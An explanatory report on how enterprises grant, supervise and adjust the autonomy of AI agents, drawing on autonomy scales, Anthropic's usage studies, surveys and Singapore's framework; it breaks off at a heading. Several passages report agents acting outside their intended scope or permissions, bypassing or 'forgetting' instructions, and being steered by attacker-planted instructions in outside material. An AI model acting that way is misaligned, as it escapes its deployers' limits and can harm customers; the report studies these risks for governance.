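# Governing autonomous AI agents in enterprises: how autonomy is granted, supervised and adjusted

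## What enterprise agents, autonomy and trust are

An AI agent is a software system that uses tools to take actions over several steps towards a goal. In the agents that companies now deploy, a large language model usually reads a request, picks an action, calls other software to carry it out, and uses the result to pick the next action. Companies use these agents to answer customers, write and release code, update records and move money. Governing agents means deciding what each one may do without asking a person, building controls that enforce those limits, and adjusting the limits as evidence accumulates. This is mainly the job of the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent, rather than the firms that built the model or the platform.

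There is no agreed definition of an agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), instead lists some common features, such as a degree of independent planning, deciding and acting over several steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary automated workflows by a loop in which the software gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome. Because an agent chooses each step in light of the last one instead of following steps that a programmer fixed beforehand, it can handle cases that nobody foresaw, but nobody can list in advance every path it will take.

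### The parts of an agent

In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, lists refunds among the business uses of agents. Suppose a retailer runs a refund agent (the retailer and all its figures are invented). A customer writes that a £35 kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the complaint, checks the order and refunds £35 to the customer's card.

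IMDA's list of components fits this agent. The model interprets the customer's message and chooses each step. Its instructions, written in ordinary language, describe its role and the retailer's refund policy. Memory holds what the agent may need from earlier exchanges, such as a claim by the same customer last month. Planning turns "my kettle is cracked" into a sequence of steps: finding the order, confirming the delivery date, looking at the photograph, working out the amount and paying it. The tools connect the agent to the retailer's systems. One searches the order database and another sends instructions to the payment system. Without the payment tool, the agent could still tell the customer that a refund was on its way, but it could not issue one.

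In the May 2026 version of its framework, IMDA added controls and logs to its list of an agent's core components. Access controls restrict what the agent can see, use or change. For example, the order tool might open only the orders of the customer who complained. Guardrails check the agent's behaviour before, during or after an action, and one might block any refund larger than the price paid. Human approvals make the agent wait for a person to approve an action. Logs record what the agent did, for debugging and accountability. Treating these as parts of the agent seems right, because agents at two retailers will behave differently if their controls differ, even with the same model and instructions. In larger deployments, many of the controls sit in an orchestration layer, the software that assigns work to agents and applies rules to their actions.

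The list also helps locate a fault. If the agent pays £350 for the kettle, it may have called the right tool with the wrong input. If it sends a replacement to a customer who asked for money, the plan was wrong, even though every tool may have worked.

### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's action-space is the set of actions its tools and permissions allow it to take. Its autonomy is how far it decides how to act without human direction or approval. According to IMDA, autonomy depends mainly on the level of human involvement and on the agent's instructions, since an agent told to "use your judgement" has more to decide than one given a detailed procedure.

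Either can be large while the other is small, as four versions of the refund agent show:

- **Small action-space, little autonomy.** The agent can look up an order when an employee asks for it, and can do nothing else.
- **Small action-space, much autonomy.** The agent reads incoming complaints day and night, groups them by likely fault and posts summaries that nobody checks beforehand. It has read-only access and cannot pay anyone.
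- **Large action-space, little autonomy.** The agent can pay any sum, cancel orders and edit customer records, but an employee triggers each step.
- **Large action-space, much autonomy.** The agent has the same powerful tools and uses them as it sees fit.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) states the distinction clearly, using "agency" for roughly what IMDA calls action-space. Its example of the second combination is an agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day. The paper treats agency and autonomy as separate levers for governing an agent.

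Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, accept the distinction but deny that a deployer can set the two independently. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances a human has to catch its errors, so the agent can work reliably only if its action-space is limited to what the model handles well alone. This is compatible with the account by Feng and colleagues, who describe which combinations are possible, while Safin and Balta describe which ones a sensible organisation would run. However, Safin and Balta's trade-off curves are a sketch not based on measurements, and they don't show how much an agent's autonomy should be reduced when it is given a particular tool.

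Their treatment of reversibility is more immediately useful. Whether an action can be undone depends on the action and how hard it is to roll back in practice, not on who authorised it. A refund to the wrong card is just as hard to recover when a manager has approved it. On their scale, a pending record that an employee can still amend sits one level below a payment.

An agent's capability, meaning how well it performs, is separate from its autonomy. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, and that developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action or let a modest one run alone on a narrow task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework from inside a large enterprise, rates what an agent can do separately from how far the company lets it use those abilities. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI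 Agents* (2026) draws a finer distinction, between permission to take part in an action and how independently the action may proceed. Under such a scheme, the refund agent could have permission to propose refunds of up to £200 and still be unable to trigger a payment.

### Five roles for the human

Feng and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy by what the user still has to do. The table lists their five user roles and adds the refund agent as an example.

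| Level and role | What the human does | Controls the role requires | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for single steps | The agent acts only on request or after approval | An employee handles the complaint and has the agent find the order |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, edits its work, takes over at will | Handover in both directions and a shared view of progress | The agent works out the amount while the employee judges the photographs |
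| 3. Consultant | Supplies expertise and preferences, and requests changes | A way to give fuller feedback than yes or no | The agent runs the case and asks how generous to be with a loyal customer |
| 4. Approver | Confirms consequential actions and clears blockages | Approval requests, on conditions the user can adjust | The agent pays up to £50 alone and needs a yes above that |
| 5. Observer | Watches the logs and can shut the agent down | An emergency off switch | The agent pays every refund it judges to be due |

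The step from consultant to approver is easy to miss because the agent stops and waits in both roles. A consultant gets an open question and can change the direction of the work, while an approver confirms or rejects a finished proposal, such as an £80 card payment. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and start to rubber-stamp proposals, a form of automation bias (the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking).

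Companies using the scheme need to be careful about what "user" means and what the observer can do. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. That includes a retailer's customer, who plainly should not be approving refunds, so in enterprise use the five roles have to describe the supervising employee. For Feng and colleagues, the observer can influence the work only by shutting the agent down, whereas Safin and Balta, adapting the same five levels, let the observer intervene. A company that sets an agent to "level 5" should know which definition applies.

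An agent's autonomy level is harder to measure than to define. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on test tasks with no help, then with approvals only, then with consultation, and so on until it passes a chosen threshold. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. But this measures how much help the agent needs, which is closer to capability than to the design decision they set out to isolate. A retailer may still keep a refund agent at level 1 even if it passes every test without help.

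### Where the levels come from

Graded scales of this kind are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five roles to sort a company's agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). They studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and manipulator arms, and their scale ran from a human who does everything to a computer that decides and acts while ignoring the human.

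Rating a machine's autonomy with a single number soon proved too coarse. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. The refund agent might gather the order details and compare them with the policy on its own, suggest an amount rather than set it, and pay only after a person clicks to approve. The label "semi-autonomous" would be accurate but almost useless to a supervisor, who needs to know which functions still involve a person.

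Research on adjustable autonomy then asked when control should pass between machine and human during the work. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes office agents at the University of Southern California that rescheduled meetings and volunteered people for presentations. An early version learned from its users when to act and when to ask, but after asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in a meeting room. The designers then had the agent act alone if it received no answer within five minutes, which led to new mistakes. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another generalised too far from a few examples and cancelled a meeting with the division director. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

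Their remedy was to price the waiting. A decision made at time *t* is worth *EQ(t)* − *W(t)*, where *EQ* is the expected quality of the decision by whoever holds control and *W* is the cost of having waited until then. Weighting that value by the probability *P(t)* that the person responds at each moment gives the expected value of asking:

*EU* = ∫ *P(t)* [*EQ(t)* − *W(t)*] *dt*

An agent can then compare asking with acting alone, or with a mixed strategy such as asking, postponing the meeting to buy time, and asking again. Scerri and colleagues report that the revised agents made thousands of sensible decisions over several months. For refunds, an approval step likewise has drawbacks as well as benefits, because the customer has to wait and the request may go unanswered. In this work, control shifted separately for each decision, whereas adaptive autonomy raises or lowers the agent's standing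 permission according to evidence, context or risk.

More autonomy scales have appeared, and their numbers do not match, so a supplier's "level 3" means little unless the scale is named. Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, proposes six tentative levels in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026); *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) has five, starting from zero. A refund agent that needs approval for every payment is at level 1 on Reavis's scale and level 2 in *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents*. If it can pay small refunds without approval, it is at level 3 on both, but level 4 on the scale by Feng and colleagues. The names of levels can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale by Morris and colleagues in which "consultant" ranks below "collaborator" because the words describe the AI's role, not the human's.

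### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

How much autonomy an agent should have depends partly on how far people can trust it. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), the source of the standard vocabulary, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine, since workload and time pressure also affect it. An employee who has to review 300 of an agent's refunds before lunch may approve them all while trusting the agent very little.

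Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and Lee and See equate it with what the automation can actually do. Trust is calibrated when it matches that capability. A company deploying an agent can observe what its staff do more easily than what they feel, so the practical test is whether their reliance on the agent matches its reliability on the task.

People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See call over-reliance misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied too heavily on automated navigation and did not intervene when it malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Under-reliance, or disuse, occurred in paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Disuse attracts less attention, but a company pays for it every day if it has an employee recheck every correct refund.

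Lee and See add that trust should be specific to each function and to the current moment. Suppose the refund agent is right on 99% of claims about parcels that never arrived and 80% of claims about damage, which it judges from photographs. The retailer would over-rely on the agent for damage if it let the agent settle both kinds of claim alone, and under-rely on it for missing parcels if it sent both kinds to an employee. An average accuracy figure would hide the problem, and so would last quarter's figure if customers have since learned to forge photographs.

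These terms can be applied to language-model agents more safely than the findings can. Lee and See drew on research into autopilots, process control and trust between people. A language-model agent can handle two similar complaints differently, and this less consistent capability makes it harder for supervisors to judge how much to trust it.

### What governance covers

Reavis suggests that more autonomous agents should need authorisation at a more senior level. A business owner could authorise an agent that needs approval for every action, a formal review board could authorise one that acts alone within boundaries, and senior executives could authorise one that runs with minimal supervision. The attraction is that anyone who wants a more autonomous agent must persuade someone more senior, but Reavis offers the scheme as a starting point for discussion and reports no trial of it.

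Companies then have to enforce the limits. Reavis insists on technical enforcement, because a written policy restricting an agent to test systems is worthless if the agent can reach the live ones. IMDA warns that an agent may also bypass or "forget" its instructions, and advises companies to enforce human approval through system-level controls where they can. For example, the refund agent might exceed a £50 ceiling set only in its instructions, whereas a ceiling built into the payment system would block any larger refund.

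People also have to supervise the agent by approving its actions beforehand, monitoring it as it works or auditing its logs later. IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, so deployers must choose where to focus their supervision.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) holds a business as responsible for what its AI agent does as for what an employee does, even where another firm designed or supplied the agent, according to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026). RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the CMA's guidance is not legally binding, but it explains how existing consumer law, which is binding, applies. A retailer whose agent wrongly refuses refunds therefore cannot send its customers to the software supplier. The retailer must decide,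 preferably before the agent starts work, who inside the company answers for a refusal that no employee saw.

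## How much autonomy companies give agents today

Evidence on how much autonomy companies give agents comes from suppliers' logs of what their agents do and from surveys that ask managers what their companies allow. The logs are more precise, but each covers one supplier's products and rarely shows what a customer does with an agent's output. Surveys cover many companies, but the managers who answer may not know what their agents are doing.

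### What usage records show

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed records. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sources. The first is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, whose sessions the company can follow from start to finish. The second is its public API, through which thousands of other organisations build Claude into their own products. There Anthropic sees individual tool calls, such as a database search, but cannot link them into sessions. If the refund agent ran on Claude, Anthropic would see the order search and the payment as two unrelated events.

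Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat from mid-January, as the number of users doubled and, Anthropic suspects, people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. The increase therefore reflects the most ambitious uses rather than ordinary ones. Running time is also a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model does the same work in a shorter turn.

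By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

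That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and the default setting pushes beginners towards approving each action. The rise in automatic approval may also partly reflect the loss of people who tried the agent, distrusted it and gave up before reaching the most experienced group. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February averaged about five a day.

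Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude classify them. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the calls took actions that appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

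The 0.8% figure offers limited reassurance because nearly half the calls were for software engineering, while customer service, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. Counting by call also makes consequential steps look rare. A refund agent might make nine searches and checks before each payment, so only 10% of its calls would be hard to undo even though its job is to pay people.

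The classification has errors in both directions. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. But a customer's employees may also review an agent's work where Anthropic cannot see it. Anthropic also cannot always tell real actions from tests. For example, it found a group of calls in which agents traded cryptocurrency with a lot of autonomy, but could not determine whether any trade went through. The data also come from a single provider, whose customers may differ from those of its rivals.

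### Who makes the decisions

Long turns and automatic approvals show how long an agent works unattended, but not how much it decides. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how users and Claude divided decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, from some 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

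So an agent can have a lot of autonomy in one respect and little in another in the same session, much as Parasuraman and colleagues argued when they split automation into separate functions. The number of actions per prompt also varied with who made the decisions. It averaged about 10 overall, about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

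People who knew more about the task also got more work out of each prompt. Sessions whose users Claude rated as novices had about five actions per prompt, compared with 12 for experts. Much of that gap reflects what experts work on. After Anthropic controlled for the kind and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to roughly 40% more actions at the top of the scale than at the bottom, compared with 140% before the controls.

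The study leaves out sessions that run without a person at the keyboard, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. These sessions presumably have the most autonomy, so the 70% figure should not be applied to agents that work overnight or inside another company's software. Neither study separates employees working under company rules from people working for themselves, so both are better evidence of how people use agents than of what companies permit.

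### What companies say in surveys

According to Anthropic's one-line summary, a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by humans. The 2026 surveys give a less clear picture.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports how readers and panel members of the technology news site VentureBeat answered questions in July and August about production changes, meaning new code or settings released to live systems. In July, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents either let agents make some of these changes without human review if they passed automated tests, or were building towards doing so within a year. In August the figure was 56%. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

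These are large changes for one month, and the samples are weak. August had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of around nine percentage points, and these respondents chose to take part. The July respondents were a separate group, and Plumb checks one difference between the two samples, which is that final purchasing decision-makers made up 44% of July's and 53% of August's. The figure also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so their larger share of the August sample does not explain the drop.

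Another result suggests that the groups differed in other ways. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Plumb attributes this to growing adoption, but companies rarely take up a new tool that fast, and a different mix of companies seems at least as likely an explanation.

The 56% also includes plans as well as current practice. In August, 32% of respondents at organisations with agents said their organisation already allowed unreviewed changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% said it was working towards this. The fall since July could have come entirely from companies dropping their plans, without any company reducing the autonomy its agents already had.

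Other surveys measured more broadly whether AI operates without a person. In September, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published a poll of 202 senior AI decision-makers at US public companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. In December, it released a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, conducted with the research firm Oxford Economics. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) covers both.

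The market research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. Pogorelec (2026) covers the survey in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, naming no sponsor but quoting the chief executive of Avanade, an IT consultancy. In a separate survey, covered in The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, the Cloud Security Alliance asked how autonomy varies with risk. The table uses the press's paraphrases, which may differ from the wording in the questionnaires.

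| What respondents reported | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Some systems work without real-time human involvement | 85% | Agent users among the 202 US decision-makers |
| A given type of AI can act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval | 54–59%, depending on the type | The 3,600 decision-makers |
| Agents act alone on low-risk tasks, with human review of riskier actions | 53% | Cloud Security Alliance respondents |
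| Agents can make or approve material business decisions | 41% | The 1,754 leaders |
| Agents can initiate financial transactions | 21% | The 1,754 leaders |
| Agents can sign and execute contracts | 19% | The 1,754 leaders |
| Deployments are fully autonomous | 13% | Cloud Security Alliance respondents |

Much of the spread in survey results comes from differences in the questions asked. A retailer with one agent that sorts complaints overnight counts toward the 85%, even if all its other agents need approval for every action. An agent that can "initiate" a payment may still need an employee to release it.

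Vanson Bourne's figures cover five kinds of AI, including robotic process automation, software that typically repeats a fixed sequence of steps. The figure for this software is 56%, slightly above the 54% for generative tools. Such scripts ran without routine approval long before language models, so the question measures automation in general rather than how much an agent decides for itself. The Cloud Security Alliance's 53% is more informative because it describes an actual arrangement, which would include a refund agent that pays small sums on its own and asks about large ones.

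EY (2026) strayed further in its March Technology Pulse Poll, defining autonomous AI as systems able to perform any intellectual task at or above human capability. That describes something close to artificial general intelligence and would exclude an AI agent that handles refunds. Survey results also change as people repeat them. EconoTimes writes that 91% of companies in EY's September poll "used" agentic AI, while Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, says they were "piloting or deploying" it, which would include trials that never involved customers.

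### How often agents go wrong, according to managers

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers for Cequence, a company that sells security for AI agents. All worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that agents at 65% of the organisations had acted outside their intended scope. TechInformed describes this as acting outside "intended scope or authorized access" and splits the 65% into 29% that reported a measurable impact on the organisation and 36% that reported a near miss caught before it did material harm.

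Other surveys report higher rates of agent problems. Only 8% of respondents to a Cloud Security Alliance survey said their agents never exceed their intended permissions, whereas just over a third of EMA's respondents knew of no such case. In EY's December survey, 99% reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that required intervention or remediation. EY did not assess severity, so the figure may count a misspelt name that an employee corrected alongside a payment to a stranger. Because almost all respondents answered yes, readers cannot use the result to distinguish well-run deployments from bad ones.

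Managers' confidence is not a reliable measure of how well their companies restrict agents' access. Cequence announced that 94% of EMA's respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, though Mascellino reports the same figure as "at least somewhat confident", a weaker claim. Only 33% gave their agents least privilege, which means access to only what a task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it.

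Many respondents also did not know about all the agents they were answering for. In the EMA survey, 47% lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, and Neely reports that 26% in EY's September poll could not detect unauthorised ones. A manager who does not know which agents are running cannot reliably say how freely they act. EY and Cequence both sell services to companies worried about AI controls. That is no reason to dismiss their numbers, but it may have influenced which questions they asked and which answers they highlighted.

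### Whether use can grow while trust falls

The records show people giving Claude Code more freedom, while VentureBeat's respondents became more cautious. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic's data end in April 2026 at the latest and mostly concern software work by individual users, whereas VentureBeat asked about company policy that summer. In software work, an engineer can let an agent edit code for 45 minutes and still review the result before it reaches customers.

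A company can also expand its use of agents while reducing what each may do. Suppose the refund agent can pay claims of up to £50 without human approval, and pays 80 of the 100 claims it handles each day this way. The retailer then cuts the limit to £20 but extends the agent to all its shops. The agent now handles 1,000 claims a day and pays 300 without approval. It has less autonomy on each claim, but the number of refunds paid without human approval has almost quadrupled.

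Competition can push companies to use agents more, whether or not they trust them. Lee and See allow for this by distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* that 47% of the decision-makers in EY's September poll knew their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% wanted faster authorisation of AI projects, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control.

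Wider use may reduce trust, because a company that runs more agents sees more of their mistakes. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents or other AI features before release had seen at least one pass these tests and then fail a customer. The survey does not show that these failures made anyone more cautious. That would require questioning the same companies before and after a failure.

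### Whether models could handle more autonomy

Anthropic argues in its February study that there is a "deployment overhang": models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, many companies are requiring approvals they don't need. Anthropic gives three pieces of evidence. The longest turns lengthened steadily instead of jumping when new models came out, which suggests that users were gradually using more of the models' existing ability. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. METR, which measures AI abilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a human nearly five hours, whereas the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

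The METR comparison is the weakest of the three, and Anthropic cautions that the two numbers are not directly comparable. The five hours measure how long the task would take a person, while the 42 minutes measure how long the agent ran, and an agent may do five hours of human work in much less time. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, in tests where failure has no consequences. No retailer would let an agent issue refunds alone if half of them were wrong. Newer models can do longer tasks than Opus 4.5, but longer tasks at the same 50% success rate would not show that agents are reliable enough to work alone.

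The staff figures could also reflect improvements in Claude over those five months, which would raise success and reduce interventions even if users had always given it exactly as much freedom as it could handle. The steady growth in long turns is better evidence because it separates changes in use from model releases to some extent. But product improvements and changes in who was using it could produce the same steady growth.

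The results depend partly on the people working with the agents. When users interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In the later study, among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, 15% of those with expert users still ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of those with novices. Claude rated both expertise and outcome from the same transcript, so it may have rated some users as more expert because their sessions recovered. Still, the gap suggests that a knowledgeable supervisor helps most when the work is going badly, which is also when an agent left alone would do the most damage.

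Agents can make up for some of this by stopping themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic concedes that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. This matters a great deal for an agent working alone, because a refund agent could ask ten needless questions and still pay a forged claim.

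The overhang probably exists for software tasks, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, so trust could grow more slowly there. Companies in those fields cannot infer from coding sessions that their approvals are unnecessary. They would need to compare similar cases handled with and without approval, and add up the cost of the errors.

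## Deciding which tasks to delegate and how freely

Before an agent starts work, the company deploying it has to decide which tasks to delegate and how much freedom to allow on each. The company lists the actions in a workflow, scores each one for the likelihood and harm of an error, sets a level of autonomy for each, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* covers all these steps and includes accounts from companies that have worked through them.

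### What Singapore's framework is

IMDA, a government agency, wrote the framework for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. Minister Josephine Teo launched it at Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from Singapore's digital ministry. Version 1.5 followed in May, after more than 60 companies commented. IMDA asks deployers to limit risks before deployment, make people accountable for the agent, build technical controls, and give users the information and training they need.

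Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance with IMDA's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company that ignores the framework must therefore still answer for an agent that pays the wrong person. In October 2026, a minister told parliament that existing regulations apply to agents and that the government was reviewing how to adapt them to greater autonomy, according to Elysia Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026).

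The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, has issued guidelines on AI risk that will start to apply to all financial institutions in October 2027. Benicia Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that it also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for AI agents.

### Scoring each action

IMDA treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood, and lists factors that affect each. An error does more harm if the field tolerates few mistakes, or if the agent can see sensitive data, reach external systems, change records as well as read them, or take actions that are hard to undo. Errors are more likely if the agent has a lot of autonomy, the task is complex, an outside supplier runs the agent, or several agents hand work to one another.

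Access to external systems appears on both lists. An agent that can send data outside the company can leak it, which raises the impact. An agent that reads outside material may find instructions planted by an attacker, which raises the likelihood. Stability Solutions, a data-integrity company, gives its internal agents as much company information as possible. It gave its first agent for outsiders a separate, selected set of data and had employees vet outsiders' messages before the agent read them.

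The table applies IMDA's factors to the invented refund agent.

| Action | Harm from an error | Likelihood of an error | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's order | Small, since the agent cannot change the record | Low | Acts alone |
| Refund a missing parcel to the card used for the purchase | Grows with the sum, and the money is hard to recover | Low, since courier records settle most claims | Acts alone up to a high limit |
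| Refund a damaged item to the same card | Grows with the sum, and the money is hard to recover | Higher, since customers supply the photographs and can forge them | Acts alone up to a low limit |
| Refuse a refund | The customer loses money and the retailer may break consumer law | Higher where the policy leaves room for judgement | An employee approves |
| Send a refund to a different account | A thief may keep the money | High, since fraudsters look for this route | Closed to the agent |

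Scoring is partly circular because autonomy is one of IMDA's likelihood factors, so the score a company uses to set the autonomy level depends on that level. The company can score an action at a provisional level and score it again if the level changes. IMDA also gives no weights or cut-offs, so two teams could follow the framework and score the same action differently. Its list of factors is more useful for catching overlooked risks than for calculating a score.

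To guard against attacks, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping how untrusted data can move through the system. For the refund agent, every customer message and photograph is untrusted data. If either can influence where the agent sends money, the retailer should block that route before deciding how much the agent may pay without human approval.

### Dayos's IT tickets

Dayos, which sells software that automates office work, used its own product to replace its internal IT ticketing system. Before the switch, it scored every type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

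About 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, were rated low in severity and fully reversible. The agent handles these without an engineer. It proposes a fix, and the employee who raised the ticket confirms or disputes it. The agent also records its reasoning and a confidence score, and a reviewer audits a selection of cases biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent investigates and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it before anything changes. Dayos does not give the agent any of the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems.

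Other companies could easily copy this scheme, which lets Dayos automate most of its tickets while leaving the most dangerous ones to people. But 60% of tickets is probably much less than 60% of the work, since resetting a password takes less time than diagnosing a failed connection. Dayos reports that replacing the old system took 45 days and cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year. It gives no error rates for the agent, so outsiders cannot tell whether Dayos divided the tickets correctly.

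The treatment of password resets looks doubtful. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, Dayos can reset it again, but it cannot undo what the impostor has already read. An audit days later would be too late to prevent that. A company should ask whether it can undo an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

Dayos's questions also leave out how likely the agent is to be wrong, which is half of IMDA's account of risk. The agent could get the same autonomy on two types of ticket where errors are equally serious, even if it was far less reliable on one of them.

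### OCBC's wealth memos

OCBC, one of Singapore's largest banks, gives its agents much less freedom. They help staff at its private-banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, prepare source-of-wealth memos, which explain how clients came by their money. The agents read tax filings, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, then draft and check the memo. Each agent has a narrow task and starts only when a predefined workflow calls it. Human reviewers validate the result, and the agents never decide whether to accept a client or grant credit.

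Dayos adjusts how much freedom the agent has for each ticket, whereas OCBC applies the same limit to every memo. OCBC's approach seems reasonable because the memos all support the same kind of serious decision, and a bank that accepts criminal money may not find out for years.

An agent that only drafts can still cause harm. Gartner (2026), a business research firm, warns that an agent's advice can anchor the judgement of the person who receives it. If a draft omits a dividend that does not fit the client's story, a reviewer who reads only the draft will miss the omission, but rereading all the documents would remove most of the time saved by using the agent. OCBC's arrangement therefore depends on how reviewers check the drafts.

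### One level for the whole agent

Gartner warns mainly against applying the same controls to every agent. Strict controls slow down simple agents and encourage employees to build their own without permission, while loose controls leave autonomous agents too free. Gartner recommends sorting agents into four levels (observe, advise, act with approval and act autonomously), with more controls at each level.

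The pharmaceutical company MSD has a similar scheme with five levels. Agents at the lower levels go through light approval, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels may also need testing and a review of how they fit into the company's systems. MSD is adding automatic policy enforcement at its gateway, a checkpoint for agents' calls to other systems, before it enables the higher levels.

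Gartner's reasoning is sound, and it also applies within a single agent. If the retailer rated the whole refund agent by its riskiest action, employees would have to approve every order search. A rating for the whole agent helps the retailer decide how much scrutiny the agent needs before launch, but the retailer still has to set limits for each action. Tencent does this with its coding agent, CodeBuddy. By default, CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs permission to edit them, and it needs that permission again in the next session.

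Gartner also predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps discovered only after incidents. Its announcement gives no sample or method, so the number is not evidence that uniform governance causes failures. Even if the forecast came true, it would be hard to interpret, because a company that demotes one agent out of fifty would count the same as one that shuts them all down. A prompt demotion may also show that a company's controls are working. Channel Dive, a trade publication, reports the forecast as 40% of companies decommissioning agents and omits demotion.

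### When human review pays

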